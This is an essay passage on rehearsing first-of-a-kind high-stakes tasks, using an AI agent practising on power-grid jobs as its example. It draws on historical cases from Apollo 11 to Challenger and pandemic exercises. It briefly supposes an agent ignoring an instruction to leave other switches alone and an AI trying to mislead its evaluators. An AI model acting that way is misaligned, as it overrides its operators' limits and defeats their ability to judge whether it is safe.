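If people learn only through use and can withdraw the technology later, the government should use it everywhere at once. The government loses 0.5 on average in the first period but finds out whether the technology is harmful. In the second period, it has a 65% chance of gaining 10, and otherwise it withdraws the technology and gets 0, so the expected total is −0.5 + 6.5 = 6. If the government waits, it learns nothing and gets 0.

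If researchers will discover the truth by the second period whether or not anyone uses the technology, waiting is worth 6.5 and using it at once is still worth 6. The government should therefore wait in this case, even though the benefit, the damage and the probability have not changed.

The last row of this table covers a technology that people can never withdraw. It is based on Gans's assumption that if half the economy uses a harmful technology, there is a 50% chance that people notice the harm in time for the second period.

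| | People learn only through use | People learn as much by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw it | Use it everywhere: 6 | Wait: 6.5 |
| They can't withdraw it | Use it in about half the economy: 1 | Wait: 6.5 |

If people can't withdraw the technology, using it everywhere at once would lose 1. Using it in half the economy is better, but still worth far less than learning without using it.

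Each assumption probably holds for different harms. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many of a technology's misuses before it is widely used. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports Gans's view that misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will help someone break into a computer, but not how ten years of chatbot use will affect schools.

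Gans's assumption also leaves out the best argument for a minor task, which is that a small trial may reveal a lot. Suppose using the technology in a tenth of the economy gives a 90% chance of noticing any harm. Even if that tenth can never switch back, the trial is worth 5.1, compared with 1 for the best policy in the bottom-left corner of the table. Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, in his Project Syndicate essay *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators either release a system immediately or first test it in a restricted setting and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

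### What makes a task truly minor

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood. Parents try to give their children surroundings where they can recover from mistakes, where "breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not". The grid company needs to choose safe practice jobs in a similar way, judging each by the worst the agent could plausibly do.

A task can be minor only if its reach is limited. An agent practising on one street should have no working connection to the switches on any other, because it might fail to follow an instruction to leave them alone. Anthropic's security exercises did not meet this condition when a configuration mistake connected supposedly simulated attacks to real organisations.

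The harm must also be repairable. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. If food spoils in a freezer during a power cut, the company can't reverse the damage, but it can pay for the food. It can't adequately repair the harm to a patient whose breathing machine stops. Whether a street job is minor may therefore depend on who lives in the street. It may also depend on how many jobs go wrong at once, for example if the agent damages five transformers and the company has only one spare.

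Repair is possible only if someone notices the harm in time. If the agent does 100 jobs a day and damages a transformer in one job out of 50, and a damaged transformer takes a month to fail, about 60 will be damaged before the first one fails. The company could inspect the transformers after each job, or do a few jobs and wait a month. Gans's essay, which Business & Finance also published, gives a much larger example. Thomas Midgley invented the refrigerant Freon and a lead additive that made car engines run better. The additive caused lead poisoning, and Freon depleted the ozone layer. Governments banned both only after people had used them on an enormous scale.

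Freon also shows how small harms can add up. A test of one leaking refrigerator, or even a thousand, would have found no measurable effect on the ozone layer. Similarly, if a circuit breaker lasts for 2,000 operations and each practice job uses four, 500 individually harmless jobs will wear it out. The company has to apply these tests to the whole programme of practice as well as to each job, and set a limit on the total wear before the first job begins.

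A task needn't do equally well on every test. The trial in a tenth of the economy was worthwhile although nobody could undo it, because its reach was small and any harm was likely to show. A change to every street at once might be acceptable if an engineer can see its effects immediately and reverse it before anyone loses power. Wide reach combined with slow detection is dangerous, because the agent will have done the task everywhere before anyone learns that it wasn't minor.

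## What rehearsal taught before first-of-a-kind tasks

A practice programme can be safe and still leave out whatever makes the large task new. The grid company may not discover that its programme has this fault until the next regional blackout. But other people have rehearsed for tasks nobody had done before, and there are detailed records of what they practised and what happened afterwards.

### The Moon landing

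By the time Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin tried to land on the Moon in July 1969, astronauts had already done almost everything else the mission required. In 1965 and 1966, NASA's Gemini crews learned to meet and dock with other craft in Earth orbit, as the lander's crew would have to do at the Moon to get home. Apollo 8's crew circled the Moon without a lander, and Apollo 9's crew tested the lander in Earth orbit.

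In May 1969, Apollo 10's crew rehearsed the whole mission except the landing. According to The Planetary Society's *Apollo 10*, Thomas Stafford and Eugene Cernan took their lander down to 15.6 kilometres above the Moon, tested its landing radar, and flew back to the main ship as though they were returning from the surface. Apollo 11's crew would start their engine for the final descent at roughly that height, so the last 12 minutes of the descent were new.

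Some people at NASA had wanted to skip the Apollo 10 rehearsal because flying so close to the Moon and then turning back seemed inefficient, according to Apollo11Space's *Apollo 10 Complete Guide*. NASA had already dropped one planned test flight after Apollo 8 went well. It kept this one mainly because it was still unsure about the Moon's gravity, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *The story of Apollo 10*. The flight also exposed an unexpected problem. NASA's *Mission Report* (1969) mentions "a few chilling moments" when the lander gyrated wildly as the crew cast off its lower half. A guidance switch had been in the wrong position, an easy mistake for the next crew to avoid.

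On Earth, astronauts practised the final descent to the Moon. At a NASA research centre in Virginia, they flew a practice lander while cables held up five-sixths of its weight to imitate lunar gravity. Near Houston, a jet engine supported the same share of a free-flying trainer's weight. This practice could itself be dangerous. In 1968, Armstrong had to eject from an early version of the trainer seconds before it crashed.

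In a simulation less than two weeks before launch, the lander's computer gave an unfamiliar alarm and a flight controller called off the landing unnecessarily. He and his colleagues then listed the alarms that required them to stop. During the real descent the computer gave several related alarms, and the controllers told the crew to carry on. The lander was also several miles off course and heading for a field of boulders, so Armstrong took over and flew on to clear ground. He had practised the kind of flying this required, although nobody had rehearsed that particular landing.

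Theory and robotic landings made up for much of what the astronauts couldn't practise. Newton's laws apply near the Moon just as they do near the Earth, and unmanned Surveyor craft had already shown that the ground would support a lander. So the Moon landing is a good example of Carlsmith's point that safer tasks can be similar enough to prepare people for a task that has to go right the first time.

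However, one success doesn't show how good the preparation was. Armstrong later said he had thought the crew had a 90% chance of getting home but only a 50% chance of landing on that attempt. Even if the true chance of landing had been 95%, success would have been less than twice as likely as at 50%, so the result barely distinguishes excellent from moderate preparation. The gap between Armstrong's two figures matters more, because it reflects the crew's ability to give up and fly back to the main ship during most of the descent.

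### A hundred tons of TNT

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb could rehearse much less of their task. On 7 May 1945 they blew up a stack of ordinary explosives in the New Mexico desert, near where they would test the bomb on 16 July in an experiment called Trinity. WSMR Museum's *The Trinity Test Site* (2020) reports that the stack contained 89.75 tons of TNT and 14.91 tons of a stronger explosive, with the combined force of about 108 tons of TNT.

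Bainbridge, the physicist who directed both tests, writes in *Trinity* (1976) that he wanted this explosion to be a full dress rehearsal for his staff. He also wanted to calibrate their instruments, because very little was known about blasts larger than a few tons.

The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so a blast with 50 times the energy produces the same pressure 3.7 times as far away. The physicists expected the bomb, on its 100-foot tower, to release the energy of 4,000 to 5,000 tons of TNT. They put the centre of the hundred-ton stack 28 feet above the ground because 28 × 3.7 is about 100.

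A lot went wrong in the May rehearsal. Electrical signals leaked from one circuit into another. Only two of 47 flash charges went off, because the staff hadn't supplied enough batteries, and two cameras took no pictures because nobody pressed the buttons. A few days later, Bainbridge held a meeting where people could air their complaints. His staff then laid about 20 miles of paved road, installed more telephone lines and found more vehicles. He credits the rehearsal with much of the success of the measurements in July.

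The rehearsal also corrected a prediction. The physicists had threaded radioactive liquid through the stack to imitate the products of the bomb. Scaling up from smaller experiments, they would have expected 10% of the radioactivity to stay in the soil within 300 feet, but they found only about 2%. The simple calculation had left out the stronger updraught that a larger explosion creates.

But the TNT couldn't show whether the bomb would work. The bomb depended on implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it. Researchers had to test that separately, without plutonium. One of these tests seemed to fail two days before Trinity, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The physicist Hans Bethe then worked out that the instruments would have given the same readings even if the implosion had been perfect, so researchers couldn't tell from the test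 whether it had worked. No amount of TNT could settle Edward Teller's earlier worry that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, either, so Bethe and others had to rule that out by calculation.

The physicists had thought the bomb would most probably yield 4,000 tons, but Bainbridge reports a measurement of 18,600 tons, and Grant (2020), in *The Trinity test*, gives 21,000. Gamma rays from the explosion fogged some photographic records and threw the readings from one set of blast gauges completely off scale. Nine of the eleven gauges of that type had produced records in the May rehearsal, which used TNT, an explosive that gives off no gamma rays.

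Simpler gauges made of metal foil did work in July. By comparing their readings with those from May, the physicists calculated that the bomb's blast equaled that of about 10,000 tons of TNT. This was well below the bomb's total energy, because a nuclear explosion releases much of its energy as heat and radiation. The rehearsal was useful for measuring the effects that the two explosions had in common, such as blast.

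Trinity was itself practice for using the bomb in war. Nobody wanted the first trial to be over enemy territory, where the enemy might get the plutonium if the bomb failed. The physicists had a 214-ton steel vessel built to hold the bomb so they could recover the plutonium from a failed test. They decided not to use it, partly because more plutonium was on the way and partly because the vessel would have ruined many of the measurements, so they would have learned less from the test.

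### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, with much more experience, American weapons scientists made a much more harmful mistake. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. The scientists had predicted about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8 according to Nuclear Weapon Archive.

The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) that Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with "dry" fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and almost all the rest was lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected lithium-7 to contribute little, but the fastest neutrons in the explosion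 split it too, which produced a large amount of extra tritium.

Their successful full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb in 1952 couldn't have revealed this reaction, because that bomb used liquid heavy hydrogen and no lithium. A small laboratory experiment that fired neutrons at lithium could have detected it. According to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, Los Alamos scientists had measured how lithium reacts with neutrons, but their method missed this reaction.

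The mistake affected some dangers more than others. By the cube-root law, 2.5 times the yield extends a given blast pressure only 36% further. The amount of radioactive fallout doesn't follow this law, and where it lands depends on the wind. Bravo was officially a test, but it did irreversible harm. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died that September.

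The scientists learned about lithium-7 from Bravo, but not all their later predictions were reliable. Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle* notes that Koon, another device in the same series, produced far less energy than they had predicted.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Shuttles had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets when its seals, which included rubber rings called O-rings, failed.

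Even taken at face value, 24 safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in eight, and the record was not clean. NASA usually recovered the used boosters from the sea, and on seven flights engineers had found heat damage to O-rings in joints of this kind. According to the Commission, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance". Each safe return with damage made later damage seem more normal, much as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments took more risks after near misses.

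The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. The forecast was much colder, but managers rejected the advice, and the air was at 36°F (2°C) at liftoff. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* points out that Thiokol had never recommended against a launch before, and that its engineers had to argue from the same data they had used to support earlier launches.

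The data were better than they looked. If one considers only the seven flights with damage, there is no clear connection with temperature, because some of them took place in warm weather. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, as the Commission did afterwards:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

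If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because people chose the comparison after the accident. But Thiokol also had results from a cheap laboratory test in 1985. In a launch, an O-ring had to seal the joint in a fraction of a second. Engineers squeezed an O-ring, released it and timed how long it took to spring back into contact. At 100°F it never lost contact, at 75°F it took 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't recovered after ten minutes.

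The earlier flights and a minor test had both revealed the fault, but the information didn't reach everyone who needed it. The Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continued opposition. It thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion the night before the launch.

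### MERS, influenza and COVID-19

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS, a coronavirus disease, to South Korea. The outbreak infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. Many South Koreans were angry with their government, which at first refused to name the hospitals involved.

Hallett (2024), who chairs the United Kingdom's official COVID-19 inquiry, reports in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* that South Korea then added hospital beds and isolation rooms, and organised public and private laboratories into a network that could expand testing quickly. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, the country soon began finding and isolating people who might spread the disease.

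MERS killed about a third of the people known to have it, and few people seemed to catch it without symptoms. COVID-19 was much less deadly but often caused no symptoms. The testing and tracing used against MERS were still useful against COVID-19, because contact tracers can find and test people who have no symptoms.

British governments held 13 major exercises for outbreaks of disease between 2003 and 2018, but their only national pandemic strategy was for influenza. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, or 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. Hallett observes that being well prepared meant being able to manage that many deaths rather than prevent them.

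The largest recent exercise, Cygnus, had the same limitation. For three days in October 2016, more than 950 people responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that was already in its seventh week, so they couldn't practise stopping it at the start.

Alice, a smaller exercise that February, came much closer to what happened in 2020. Officials imagined a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50, with 650 possible contacts. They discussed quarantine, asked how South Korea had managed, and agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak. The health department never assigned these actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper. Nobody asked how to stop a disease like the one in Alice from spreading on the scale imagined in Cygnus.

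The final report on Cygnus warned that Britain's plans couldn't cope with a severe pandemic, but the board that was supposed to improve them then went a year without meeting. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Hallett thinks the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild, also gave British governments a false sense of security. A test that nearly every agent passes can mislead in the same way.

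Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told her inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing one. He had been in charge of those plans for 18 months, so he had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited. But South Korea's experience supports him, because after MERS it had built a way to stop an outbreak. Britain already used testing, tracing and isolation for rare dangerous diseases, and Hallett thinks it could have prepared to expand them.

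By the summer of 2023, the United Kingdom had recorded over 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19. South Korea had recorded about 35,000, roughly a fifth as many per person. Practice can explain only part of this difference. The countries counted deaths differently, and the United Kingdom entered the pandemic with widespread poor health and overstretched hospitals. South Korea could also close its borders more easily, and most of its infections came after vaccination.

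### Comparing the cases

The same four questions apply to each case. Could people test parts of the task separately? Did they have a theory that linked the trial to the real event? Did the trial take place under the same physical or social conditions? And did people change their plans after a warning?

| Case | Separate tests of the parts | Theory | Same conditions | Plans changed after warnings |
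|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 | Nearly all | Strong | Yes, except for the final descent | Yes |
| Trinity | Measurements and implosion, but not the nuclear explosion | Strong for blast, weaker for total yield | For blast, but not for radiation | Yes |
| Castle Bravo | Possible, but a faulty test missed a reaction | Incomplete, though nobody realised | No, because the fuel was new | No clear warning |
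| Challenger | Yes, including the seals in the cold | Partial | No, because it was colder | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Strong for testing and tracing | Partly | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Possible, but no exercise included mass testing or tracing | Available, but the strategy assumed it wouldn't help | No | Mostly not |

Success depended more on choosing the right part of the task and testing it properly than on whether the task could be divided into parts. People could have tested the crucial part of every task except the nuclear explosion at Trinity, including the tasks that failed. The last column fits the outcomes best, but this is partly hindsight, since few people look for warnings that NASA may have ignored before a success like Apollo 11.

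Castle Bravo is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on practice. At Challenger's launch and in British pandemic planning, somebody had noticed the problem and others failed to act. Before Bravo, the scientists were competent and had recently succeeded at full scale, but they had no clear sign that one of their assumptions was wrong. They knew the fuel was new but not that the difference mattered. If asked beforehand, they would probably have said their theory covered it.

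These cases can't show how often rehearsal works, because they are famous for going spectacularly well or badly. Historians write much less about ordinary first attempts that succeeded with little practice, or about well-rehearsed projects that quietly failed. Six cases also can't show which of the four yes-or-no questions matters most, because the answers can combine in 16 ways. And in none of these cases was the thing people misjudged trying to mislead them, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI might.

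The cases suggest that the grid company could prepare by listing every known difference between its practice jobs and a regional blackout, including those that seem harmless, and testing each one separately, as Thiokol did when it cooled an O-ring. It should also allow for differences that nobody has listed. Before Trinity, medical planners calculated the effects of an explosion of 100,000 tons, 25 times the most probable yield, so the July explosion, though larger than expected, was well within what they had considered. Bravo's yield, by contrast, was almost twice its designers' highest estimate. The company might get a margin like Trinity's by restarting a few districts at a time and keeping the ability to disconnect them, so that the engineers can stop partway through, as Armstrong could for most of his descent.
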